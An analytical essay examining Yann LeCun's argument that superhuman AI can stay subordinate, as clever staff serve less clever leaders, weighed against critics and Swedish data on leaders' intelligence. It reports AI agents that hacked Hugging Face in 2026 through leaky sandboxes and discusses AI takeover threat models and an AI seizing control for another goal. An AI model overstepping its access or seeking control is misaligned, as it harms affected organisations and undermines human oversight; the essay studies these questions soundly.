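# Does greater intelligence bring power? Yann LeCun's argument from human leaders and their staff

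## What LeCun claims and what he is answering

People have worried since the early days of computing that machines more intelligent than humans would end up ruling them. They reason that intelligence gave humans control over the rest of the living world, so a more intelligent newcomer would take that control away. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), thinks this inference is bad. One of his arguments is that the most intelligent people are mostly not in charge, and that leaders routinely direct staff who are more intelligent than they are. So machines could be more intelligent than people and still take orders from them.

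LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technique behind present-day AI. According to the World Economic Forum's *Yann LeCun*, he was chief AI scientist at Meta and is now a professor at New York University and executive chairman of AMI Labs, which he founded.

The worry LeCun is answering takes more than one form. Griffiths (2023), who runs the Canadian outlet The Hub, interviewed both sides before the Munk Debate of 22 June 2023, a public debate in Toronto on whether AI research threatens human existence. LeCun's opponent Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, told him that the idea that "intelligence gives power" goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought that a gradual loss of control was the most likely outcome. Power here means the ability to get what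 one wants even when others want something else. The machines at issue are superhuman AI systems, which outperform the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Tegmark's account doesn't require the machines to want to rule anybody. He compared a rogue AI to people who cut down a rainforest for money and wipe out the species living there as a by-product. He also described a slower route, in which firms and armies that keep humans in charge lose out to those that hand their decisions to AI, until humans control very little.

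LeCun usually describes the worry differently. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue against the fear of "power-hungry robots deciding, of their own volition, to take over the world". His argument directly addresses that fear. It is harder to say how well it answers Tegmark's version, and most of the later dispute is about that question.

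LeCun has written that there is "no doubt" that AI systems will one day be more intelligent than humans in every domain that humans can handle, as The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports. His claim is about what happens after that.

### The cleverest are not in charge

In 2019 LeCun and Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, which is the wish for rank over others for its own sake and is found in many social animals. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. The goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In animals, natural selection supplied it by favouring whatever helped them survive and reproduce, and among our primate ancestors intelligence also helped individuals win rank. That history makes intelligence and the drive to dominate look inseparable. An AI system has no such history, so on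 this account it would have only the goals that people gave it.

Most of LeCun and Zador's evidence came from other animals. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are also intelligent, and live largely alone. LeCun and Zador concluded that the pursuit of dominance is associated with testosterone more than with intelligence. They extended the point to people in a single sentence, writing that "those who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest among us", but gave no figures to support it.

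LeCun was still making this argument in June 2023, when he said in the interview with Griffiths that he did not believe at all that an intelligent system must dominate, and that "it's not even true of humans". He said that the smartest people generally do not want to be leaders and that there are "plenty of examples in the international political scene", but he named nobody. He also repeated the orangutan example in a simpler form, saying that orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody, whereas the 2019 article had acknowledged that competing males sometimes fight over females.

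The best-known version of the argument is a 2023 post on X, in which LeCun wrote that humans would remain the "apex species" even after AI overtook them. He said the main fallacy in the debate about AI and extinction is equating intelligence with dominance, which he considered a mistake even among humans. He argued that the smartest people do not dominate the rest and, more importantly, are not the ones who want to. On this view, leaders differ from other people in the strength of the drive to dominate that evolution happened to give them. The Decoder quotes him as saying that this drive has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence".

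In October 2023 LeCun told the Financial Times that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate, Albert Einstein and his fellow scientists would have been "both rich and powerful", and they were neither. Business Insider carried the remark, and Gizmodo replied that Einstein was a worldwide celebrity in his own lifetime. That reply does little to weaken LeCun's point, because fame is not command over other people. But LeCun's argument assumes that brilliant people who wanted to dominate would have succeeded, which requires them to be fairly good at getting power. This is close to what Tegmark believes. Strictly, the Einstein example is evidence about what clever people want, and it leaves open what they could get if they tried.

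Billy Perrigo pressed LeCun harder on this point than other journalists did when he interviewed him for TIME on 26 January 2024. LeCun again said that the smartest do not want to dominate and that, on the international political scene, "it's not the smartest among us who are the chiefs". Perrigo answered that people with the urge to dominate do end up in power. LeCun said that this desire is not correlated with intelligence at all. He said he knows many people who are superb at solving problems and have no desire to be anyone's boss, and counted himself among them. Perrigo replied that the desire is still "correlated with domination".

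LeCun accepted that some humans have the drive to dominate, attributed it to evolution, and said that orangutans, being solitary, have no use for it. Perrigo replied that this was why humans, not orangutans, are the dominant species. LeCun did not address the comparison between species and returned to how people would build AI. He said they would set its goals, and it would be stupid to include a goal of dominating its makers. He added that nobody would buy such a system anyway.

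These statements shift between who wants power and who has it. The 2019 article is about those who *seek* power, the TIME interview is about those who *are* the chiefs, and the post on X is about both. The two groups could differ. Clever people might be uninterested in ruling but very good at it when they try, or they might be as ambitious as anyone but lose to rivals with more charm or better connections. The existence of politicians who are no geniuses is consistent with either possibility.

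### Leaders with cleverer staff

LeCun also wrote on Twitter, while he was still at Meta, that most people "have no problem leading groups of people who are smarter than themselves", and that political, business and military leaders often have staff and advisers who are smarter than they are, individually or collectively. He asked why anyone would feel threatened by leading machines of that kind, and added that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission* reports the posts and the angry replies from readers who thought they echoed an old defence of slavery and colonialism. LeCun answered that human societies plainly do have hierarchies, but that this does not make any particular hierarchy natural or preordained.

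In the "apex species" post, LeCun turned the observation into a design goal: "We will design AI to be like the supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member." He added that most staff members have no desire to take their leader's place, which the shorter versions tend to omit. That point matters a good deal, because a leader with brilliant subordinates is safe only if they are content to remain subordinates or can do little about it if they are not.

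Since 2025, LeCun has usually made his case by comparing superhuman AI to employees who are smarter than their manager but still take direction. At Nvidia's developer conference in March 2025, he told Bill Dally, the chip company's chief scientist, that "we're going to be their boss", even if the AI systems are superintelligent (his word for what this report calls superhuman). He said everyone would have a "staff of superintelligent, beautiful people kind of working for us". He meant this as good news. *‘We’re Going to Be Their Boss’* (Shibu, 2025) also quotes him as saying that he likes working with people smarter than himself and that "it's the greatest thing in the world".

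LeCun makes a more careful version of the argument in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), published in the journal *Dædalus* early that year. James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, asked him whether AI would one day make scientific discoveries on its own. LeCun replied that for a long time scientists' relationship with AI systems will be roughly that of a doctoral adviser with a student. The adviser picks a promising area, and the student goes off and comes back with something interesting. AI would be "a staff of diligent research assistants", perhaps better than the scientists at solving individual problems and even at research itself, but "we will still be their boss", because people would keep deciding what the systems should work on.

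LeCun himself pointed out that this comparison fails in one respect. A doctoral student is supposed to become autonomous eventually, and he does not want that for AI. Later in the same conversation he described how he likes to run a laboratory of human scientists: hire the best people, point them in a good direction and leave them alone, since a manager who interferes too much gets only the results he expected. Manyika asked whether one should then treat the best AI systems the same way. LeCun said only if all the main ideas for building AI are already in place, and he thinks several are missing. His answer is slightly awkward because the more a boss gains from leaving brilliant staff alone, the less he directs them day to day and the more he depends on their wanting roughly what he wants.

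LeCun gave his fullest public statement of this comparison at the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026 (transcribed in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation*, 2026). He said that people will relate to intelligent AI systems as leaders in business, politics or academia relate to their staff, and that everyone will manage a staff of intelligent machines. He said of these machines, "They'll do our bidding. They might be smarter than us."

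He then argued that this is nothing strange, because academics and politicians already work with people smarter than they are, and recruit them on purpose to be more productive. Graduate students teach their professor, he said, and many politicians are "surrounded by people who are smarter than them". In 2023 he had used politicians to argue that the smartest people do not rule, and he now used them to argue that smart people will work for the less smart. By May, in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, the idea had become career advice: "Everyone is going to be a boss". For people whose staff are AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), skill at managing humans would matter less and a sense of strategy would matter more.

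From 2019 to 2026, LeCun repeatedly observes that the most intelligent people seldom rule and that very able people commonly work under less able leaders. He uses the first observation to argue that intelligence does not bring power by itself, and the second to argue that an arrangement in which the leader is less intelligent than the staff can be stable and even pleasant for the leader. To apply these observations to AI, he must also claim that engineers can build systems with the temperament of a good subordinate. He has made that claim confidently but in limited detail. In 2023 he told Griffiths that he had thought a lot about designing AI for safety and had arrived at "a potential solution, which we haven't built". He acknowledged that nobody therefore knew whether it worked, but he was not worried.

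### Autumn 2026

LeCun was no more worried three years later. Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (1 October 2026) that LeCun was not concerned "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and that he blamed that year's incidents with runaway AI agents on poor design and oversight by the companies running them.

In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun gave a different reason. He called an AI takeover science fiction because present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. This is compatible with his comparison with leaders and their staff, since a system can be both too limited to rule and disinclined to. But it is reassuring only while the limits last. It is also in tension with the claim that intelligence and dominance are unrelated, because if today's systems can't control anyone for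 lack of intelligence, then intelligence has something to do with control.

In November a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving and urged people not to hand over the controls. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* that LeCun was unimpressed and said an AI that still cannot drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. That comment and the remark in Seoul are about the AI of 2026, while the comparison with leaders and their staff is about an AI that is smarter than the people giving it orders.

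## The argument premise by premise

The meanings of "smarter" and "in charge" determine what the comparison with leaders and staff can show about a superhuman AI, and LeCun uses both terms loosely, as people do in interviews. A brilliant physicist who holds no office has far more *reasoning ability* than a head of state who would get an ordinary score on an intelligence test. Reasoning ability is intelligence in the narrow sense, which IQ tests and the aptitude tests armies give to recruits measure.

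*Goal-achieving ability* is intelligence in a broad sense, meaning how well an agent achieves its aims across many settings. It isn't obvious whether the physicist or the head of state has more of it. The physicist can solve equations but perhaps never persuade a budget committee, while the head of state can win over a hall of hostile delegates but couldn't follow the physicist's simplest paper.

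*Power*, the ability to get one's way against other people's wishes, is easier to compare, because the head of state has much more of it than his staff. Most of his power is *authority*, which depends on other people accepting his right to give orders. If he loses an election, he will be as intelligent and charming as before, but the army will take its orders from somebody else.

But power can come without authority. Suppose the physicist found a quick way to break the encryption that banks use. She could get a lot that other people didn't want her to have, without anyone accepting her right to it. The loggers in Tegmark's example have this sort of power over the animals in the forest. LeCun's examples nearly all concern authority. In the "apex species" post he defined the apex species as the one that sets the overall agenda, which is roughly what a head of state does. His examples may show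 that clever people seldom hold authority and that they readily accept it in others, but they are much weaker evidence about what a clever agent could get without authority.

### Patel's dilemma

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts being asked what intelligence is. He answered with the broad sense of the word, the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person said that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had more or less defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

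He could use the narrow sense, skill at handling abstract concepts and rotating shapes in one's head, but the most powerful people clearly don't have the most of this skill. Patel suggests, without data, that extreme power might correlate even less with it than with height, and observes that "the physicists are not running the world". So the claim that intelligence brings power seems to be either true by definition or doubtful, depending on which sense is meant.

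The Stalin half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because the broad definition covers achieving goals "across a wide range of domains". Stalin rose inside one party in one country after a revolution, and nobody knows how he would have done as a chemist or as a grocer in a foreign country. Goal-achieving ability is about how well an agent would do from many starting points, whereas power is what someone can do from their actual position, so a dull prince may have plenty of power. Because the two are distinct, the claim that goal-achieving ability tends to bring power isn't empty. It is very hard to test on people, though, since each person gets only one starting point and the historical record is mostly about the winners.

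If LeCun means reasoning ability, his observation that the smartest people rarely rule is a factual claim, and probably true. But it shows less than he wants. A reader of Patel's essay objected that intelligence can contribute a lot to power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, because charisma, appetite for risk and the desire for power also matter. The reader asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

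The same point can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the most intelligent person in every thousand were twenty times as likely as anyone else to become head of state. The share of heads of state from that group would be (0.001 × 20) / (0.001 × 20 + 0.999 × 1), or about 2%. Leaders would rarely be the most intelligent people, even though being that intelligent made a person twenty times as likely to become one.

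If by intelligence LeCun means the ability to achieve goals, his observation about leaders is doubtful. Someone who has reached the top of a government against determined rivals has shown a good deal of that ability, whatever his test scores. The definition that LeCun and Zador gave in 2019 is broad enough to include this, since a party boss who counts votes well and remembers who resents whom is applying knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. Yet LeCun's examples of clever people are Einstein, graduate students and excellent problem-solvers who don't want to manage anyone.

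This matters for AI because the system LeCun has in mind would outdo humans in every domain they can handle, including persuasion, negotiation and office politics, where the physicist may be hopeless. To apply the physicist example to AI, he would have to argue either that superhuman AI will have similarly uneven abilities, or that an agent superb at politics would still not gain power.

Patel argues that AI systems' abilities are lopsided, at least for now. The systems are getting smarter through training on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he thinks skill at those tasks has little to do with power, which comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. But he accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, so his reassurance would no longer hold if developers started training AI for political skill.

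People who fear AI have faced a similar charge of using "intelligence" in two senses. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, took the standard argument to have two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go along with any goal. Müller and Cannon concluded that losing control requires "general intelligence" while the orthogonality thesis requires only "instrumental intelligence", roughly skill at finding means to an end. The argument is therefore invalid, in their view, because its premises rely on different senses of the word.

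*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. That seems right, because an agent that is extremely good at finding means to its ends, and that treats human resistance as one more obstacle, would be hard to stop even without any further kind of wisdom. LeCun also can't easily use Müller and Cannon's objection, because he defines intelligence in the instrumental sense, as a means to goals that come from elsewhere.

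### The premises

With the loose words replaced, the things LeCun has said since 2019 make up an argument of roughly this form:

1. The people with the most reasoning ability seldom hold the most power.
2. They seldom want it, either. The drive to dominate is unrelated to intelligence, and some people have it because humans evolved as a social species with hierarchies.
3. Leaders routinely direct staff who reason better than they do, and most of those staff have no wish to replace them.
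4. So intelligence alone brings neither power nor the wish for it.
5. AI systems did not evolve, and will have whatever drives engineers give them.
6. Engineers will give them a drive to defer to people and no drive to dominate.
7. A superhuman AI would stand to people much as very clever people stand to everyone else.
8. So people will go on directing superhuman AI, as leaders direct their staff.

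LeCun tends to introduce premise 7 through similes about staff and students, and he defends it less than the other premises. The list also combines three claims that could be true or false independently. The *ability claim* is that clever people do not get power. The *motive claim* is that clever people do not want power. The *design claim* is that engineers will build AI to serve.

Suppose that only the ability claim is true, so clever people try for power but mostly fail. A superhuman AI that tried to take control might then fail too, though this wouldn't tell us whether it would try. That conclusion also assumes that whatever stops clever people would stop the AI. A clever person has one body and one working life, and needs thousands of other people to go along with her plans. A reader who replied to Patel pointed out that an AI could run as thousands of nearly identical copies, which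 might provide the cooperation that a person needs from others.

The argument also uses the same facts twice. If clever people mostly don't want power, they will be scarce in high office however good they would be at getting there, so their scarcity isn't evidence that they would fail. Evidence for the ability claim has to come from clever people who tried to gain power. In his 2023 post, LeCun called the point about wanting power the more important one, so he would presumably give up the ability claim first.

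The motive claim is stronger. If the wish to rule is unrelated to intelligence, it is a mistake to argue that making a machine more intelligent will by itself make it want to rule. But this shows only that the machine need not want to rule, and LeCun's conclusion requires that it will not. He needs to add that nothing else will give the machine a reason to seek control. Training might give it one by accident. Control might also help it achieve another goal, as when a hospital director who doesn't enjoy bossing people about takes over the neighbouring clinics to shorten waiting lists.

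The motive claim is also very close to the orthogonality thesis, which people who fear AI rely on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used that thesis to argue that a very intelligent machine could have a goal that is terrible for humans, such as turning everything into paperclips. LeCun uses nearly the same idea to argue that such a machine could have no harmful goal. Both conclusions follow because they are only about what is possible, and the goals a machine actually has depend on how people build it.

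*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the shared idea that intelligence is separate from goals. It argues that intelligence in evolved creatures already includes values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The paper therefore calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic". LeCun would welcome that conclusion, but to accept the reasoning he would have to give up his own separation of intelligence from goals. The reasoning also concerns organisms that evolved, and he insists that AI did not.

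The design claim could be enough to establish the conclusion by itself. If engineers can reliably build superhuman AI that defers to people, and everyone who builds superhuman AI makes it that way, then people stay in charge whether or not clever humans crave power or could get it. The facts about politicians and their advisers would still give some support, because they show that very able minds can be content to work for less able ones, so engineers are at least aiming at something possible.

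JRJ's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), a Chinese report on LeCun's appearance in Seoul, partly explains how he thinks engineers will do this. He accepted that users can talk today's language models out of their safety rules, and that fine-tuning (further training to adjust a model's behaviour) can hardly constrain them completely. He expects future systems that pursue explicit objectives to check safety constraints before they act. He said that this would not be simple, but that engineers can solve it. 박 reports a more casual remark from the same day, that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. The design claim is therefore largely a forecast about machines that nobody has yet built at anything close to superhuman level.

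Premise 6 also has to cover judgement about what people would object to, as well as willingness to follow orders. LeCun told Forlini that the agents in the 2026 incidents, including the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments that are supposed to keep such software away from outside systems. If he is right, a machine can do as it is told and still break into another company's computers. A good human assistant would usually guess that the boss didn't want that, but a "drive to submit" doesn't obviously include that kind of judgement.

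### Whether LeCun contradicts himself

In his remark in Seoul about the limits of current AI, LeCun seems to grant that intelligence matters to power. He also seemed to grant this in 2019, when he and Zador wrote that intelligence was "key to social dominance" during our evolution.

On the most charitable reading, LeCun's argument is that a takeover requires both the ability and the desire to dominate. He and Zador addressed the desire in Scientific American in 2019, where they wrote that intelligence does not generate the drive for domination "any more than horns do". Bigger horns may help a stag win fights, but they don't make him want to fight. Likewise, intelligence helps an animal win rank if it already wants rank. On this reading, LeCun's remark about our ancestors is about ability, and in Seoul he was saying that present systems lack even that.

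His other comments in Seoul fit this reading. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports him saying that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. An agent that can't foresee the consequences of its actions is poorly equipped to run anything. The reading also makes sense of LeCun's remark about Einstein, which assumed that the smartest people would have become rich and powerful if they had wanted to.

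So LeCun can be consistent, but only by giving up the claim that greater intelligence doesn't bring the ability to take power. If intelligence is a good means to power for those who want it, a superhuman AI would be able to take control and would refrain only because it didn't want to. The failure of clever people to rule wouldn't show that we were safe from an AI that did want control.

LeCun also has a defence that doesn't depend on the comparison with politicians. 박 reports his view that AI develops gradually and in many fields, so a system with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and rule. If so, people might find and correct bad designs in weak systems before building strong ones. This defence is more promising than the one about clever staff, but it depends on the faults showing up early and on companies stopping to fix them.

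### Pinker, Chollet and Cegłowski

The psychologist Steven Pinker made much the same motive claim four years before LeCun and Zador. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) argued that stories about AI takeover project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He attributed despots to the way natural selection shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote, and he asked why so few people predicting doom imagined AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

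Pinker doesn't need to claim that rulers are less clever than their advisers. His version omits premises 1 and 3 and is little weaker for it, which suggests that LeCun's could omit them too. To support the design claim, Pinker relied on the common sense that already goes into food processors and table saws, and on having plenty of time, since he thought progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". His view that progress was slow has not held up well. JRJ reports that by October 2026 even LeCun granted that AI can prove theorems and pass professional examinations, though he added that robots still struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do.

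Pinker later added an ability claim. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he called it a fallacy to treat intelligence as a potion that can solve any problem. He argued that real knowledge has to come from dealing with the world one domain at a time, and that faster computing won't replace that. He wrote that without human cooperation, an AI with a will to power would remain an "impotent brain in a vat". Unlike LeCun's ability claim, this one concerns how much any mind depends on factories, power stations and other people, so it would hold even if every president were highly intelligent.

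But it holds only while people keep control of those things. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, says that an AI could not build the processors and robots it needs unless people helped it take over much of the world's machinery and infrastructure. He evidently thought this far-fetched. Yet LeCun looks forward to a time when everyone manages a staff of machines, and people would then willingly hand over large parts of the world's work, believing they were still in charge.

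Pinker's two lines of thought are also in tension when he discusses machines that follow a goal too literally. He replies in Popular Science that interpreting what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, so a brilliant machine wouldn't make such silly mistakes. But if goals are separate from intelligence, as he also insists, a machine could understand what its makers meant and still not be motivated to do it, just as con artists can understand their victims' wishes without wanting to fulfill them.

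The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby made another version of the motive claim in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015). He wrote that people project "primate dominance dramas" onto AI systems that were at most trivially motivated and could take only a narrow range of actions. He thought it would be insane to turn them into motivated agents able to act on the world. This gives LeCun little support, because a staff of AI agents that plan and carry out work is close to what Tooby advised against building.

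François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, made the ability claim in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human level. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about AI, quotes him at length. "Intelligence is not a superpower", Chollet wrote. If the brain mattered most, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and "would take over the world". In his view they don't, because most of a person's ability comes from outside the brain, from language, tools and accumulated knowledge. He argued that a clever human who grew up in the jungle would be a hairless ape, and that an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body would probably do no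 better than a smart person today.

In the passages MIRI quotes, Chollet doesn't ask what clever people want, so the motive claim is an obvious rival explanation for why they haven't taken over. MIRI instead replies that Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, so his life is poor evidence about a machine with either advantage. It adds that the best human performance doesn't set a general limit. No human could have rediscovered Go strategy alone and then beaten the world's best players, but the program AlphaGo Zero did so in three days.

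The Go example shows that human limits can be exceeded, which weakens Chollet's inference about problem-solving but establishes less about power. Patel warns that games such as Go mislead our intuitions about power, because they isolate and reward strategic reasoning, while a ruler needs people to accept his orders. Chollet expected the ability to solve great problems and control over one's circumstances to arrive together. AI can now prove theorems, as LeCun acknowledged in the remarks that JRJ reports, but that skill has not given it control over anybody. This mildly supports LeCun, though proving a theorem can hardly show whether a system would win a struggle for power.

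In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words), the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski argued that intelligence need not bring either the motive or the ability to gain power. His example for motive was his old roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who lay around all day playing World of Warcraft. For ability, he imagined Einstein trying to get a cat into its carrier. If the cat doesn't want to go in, Einstein can't persuade it and will have to use force, which the cat can resist fairly well. Cegłowski also cited the Australian army's campaign against the emus in the 1930s, which the emus won.

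Cegłowski's example of one roommate is enough to show that a person can have great intelligence without great ambition. But Idle Words also rejects the orthogonality thesis, arguing that complex minds are likely to have complex motivations. If intelligence does shape what a mind wants, Cegłowski can't be as relaxed about what a superhuman mind would want as his roommate example suggests.

The example of Einstein's cat gives LeCun's argument little support. It shows that a far more intelligent agent can fail to get its way on a particular afternoon, which is a reason not to call a superhuman AI all-powerful. But most owners do get the cat to the vet eventually, with a towel or some tuna. LeCun also needs to show much more than resistance, because in his picture people direct the machines. A cat that stays out of its carrier has resisted Einstein, but it doesn't tell him what to work on, and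 he still decides where they live.

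## How intelligent leaders are, and what that shows

LeCun and Zador gave no figures for their claim that people who seek power are rarely the smartest, and in later remarks LeCun relied on listeners to think of a few politicians and agree. Conscription records provide better evidence, though they leave out women. For decades the Swedish and Finnish armies tested the reasoning ability of nearly every young man, and researchers have since matched the scores to the men's later offices, jobs and incomes. Most of the men took the tests at 18 or 19, so the results can't reflect anything they learned from being in charge.

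### Politicians

In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) linked the Swedish army's test scores to the party lists for national and municipal elections from 1982 to 2010, which contain more than 200,000 people. The scores covered men born between 1951 and 1980. The army scores reasoning from 1 to 9, and each step is half a standard deviation, or between seven and eight IQ points. The top 4% get a 9, which means an IQ of about 126 or higher.

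The average man scored 5.1. Elected municipal councillors averaged 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. The average member of parliament was therefore 0.84 standard deviations above the population average, which corresponds to an IQ of about 113. Roughly one man in five scores higher.

Swedish politicians are cleverer than the people they represent, by a clear but modest margin. Dal Bó and colleagues also compared them with other occupations, using only data from 2011, when members of parliament scored slightly lower on average. The leadership score in the table comes from an interview in which an army psychologist rated each man's maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability.

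| Swedish men, 2011 | Reasoning score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

These results illustrate LeCun's argument very well. The doctors and economists reason better than the people who govern them, and the economists score lower than mayors and members of parliament on the psychologists' measure of leadership. The leadership score needs some care, though, because the psychologists saw each man's reasoning score before the interview and fully assessed leadership only in men who scored at least 5 for reasoning. The two scores are therefore not independent, and their correlation is 0.34.

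Dal Bó and colleagues describe ability as rising steadily with political power. That is true from councillor to mayor, but it is doubtful that members of parliament, who score higher than mayors, also have more power. The researchers report that Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, since municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's GDP. So near the top, the people who reason better don't always have the more powerful job.

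Family background explains only a small part of the politicians' advantage. Councillors' lead over their own brothers was 70% as large as their lead over the population. If councillors had owed their education and their seats simply to being born into good families, their brothers would have scored about as well as they did.

### Chief executives

In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the same army tests to study business. Their sample was 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978, of whom about 26,000 ran a company at some time between 2004 and 2010. Only 148 ran a large one, with assets above 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion).

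Company heads' average reasoning scores rose with the size of the company, from 6.0 at the smallest firms to 7.2 at the large ones, compared with 5.15 for all men. The median head of a large company reasoned better than 83% of men, but more than 200,000 men in the sample reasoned better than he did.

About 17% of the Swedish men who headed large companies had the top mark for reasoning, compared with 28% of the male doctors. Because there are so many more doctors, these percentages work out at about 2,600 doctors with the top mark and only 25 heads of large companies.

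But the same figures show that the cleverest men, those with the top mark, were about twelve times as likely to run a large company as men with a 5, the middle mark. Men with the top mark made up 4.2% of the population and supplied 25 of the 148 large-company heads, while men with a 5 made up 22.3% and supplied 11. With counts this small, the ratio could easily have been eight or twenty, but it is clearly well above one.

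LeCun's observation is about how clever leaders are, whereas the fear he is answering is about how high a very clever agent would rise. The Swedish figures are reassuring about how clever leaders are, but less reassuring about how high clever people rise.

The median head of a large Swedish company was taller than 74% of men, but he stood out more in reasoning. For Swedish executives, this contradicts Patel's guess that extreme power might correlate less with reasoning than with height. Adams and colleagues estimated how much each trait contributed to a man's chance of becoming a chief executive, and gave reasoning a weight of 31%, height 12% and the psychologists' rating of character 58%. By these weights, an extra centimetre of height helped about as much as 0.9 IQ points. Character at 18 had nearly twice the weight of reasoning, which fits Patel's broader point that power comes largely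 from getting others to cooperate.

Founders of family firms scored lower than the heads of companies that no family controlled, 5.8 against 6.3. When Adams and colleagues compared men who ran firms of the same size in the same industry, about half of the gap between founders and hired managers remained. This mildly favours LeCun, because founders don't need a board to appoint them, and one might expect intelligence to count for more when nobody else has to approve. However, most founders ran small companies, which gave them little power.

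American executives look far more exceptional in some studies, but those studies use a weaker measure. Adams and colleagues cite an estimate by the psychologist Jonathan Wai that 38.6% of the heads of Fortune 500 companies, the largest American firms by revenue, had attended a university whose entry scores probably put them in the top 1% for ability. In Sweden, only 17% of the heads of large companies were in the top 4%. Some of the difference may be real, because Fortune 500 companies are bigger on average than the Swedish ones. But Wai inferred executives' ability from the universities they attended, and people get into universities for reasons besides reasoning ability. Dal Bó and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.51 between Swedish men's years of schooling and their reasoning scores, and they warn that education also reflects luck and social class. Even by Wai's estimate, most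 of the executives had not attended such a selective university.

### Whether a leader can be too clever

Outside Scandinavia, most of the evidence comes from psychologists, who have usually asked whether intelligent people become leaders in small groups or whether colleagues think they lead well. Judge, Colbert and Ilies pooled 151 such samples in *Intelligence and leadership* (2004) and found a correlation of 0.27, or 0.21 without a correction for restricted range. Researchers make that correction because many studies cover only people already in demanding jobs, where low scorers are scarce, which makes intelligence look less important than it would in the whole population.

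A correlation of 0.27 means that differences in intelligence account for about 7% of the differences in leadership. The correlation was stronger when researchers measured intelligence by other people's impressions than by a written test. One likely reason is that people assume leaders are intelligent.

This kind of correlation measures how well a straight line fits the data, with every extra IQ point helping by the same amount. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued in 1985 that the line should bend downwards, because followers can't understand a leader who is far cleverer than they are. Antonakis, House and Simonton set out and tested this theory in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017).

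Suppose a leader stands *x* standard deviations above the average of the group, and write Φ(*x*) for the share of the group who score below *x*. Simonton assumed that people can follow someone up to one standard deviation cleverer than themselves. The share who are less clever than the leader but can still follow is then Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x* − 1). The share who are cleverer than the leader, and might show him up, is 1 − Φ(*x*). Subtracting the critics from the followers gives his influence:

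2Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x* − 1) − 1

This is greatest when *x* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2 standard deviations (18 IQ points) above the group. Antonakis and colleagues put the average IQ of office workers under a middle manager at about 106, so they expected the best-regarded managers to score about 124.

Researchers gave an IQ test to 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies, and had subordinates, peers and superiors rate how each one led. After adjusting for personality, age, sex, company and country, they found that ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that the decline was statistically clear only above 128. It adds that the cleverest managers made less use of good leadership methods but didn't lead in more harmful ways, such as neglecting their staff.

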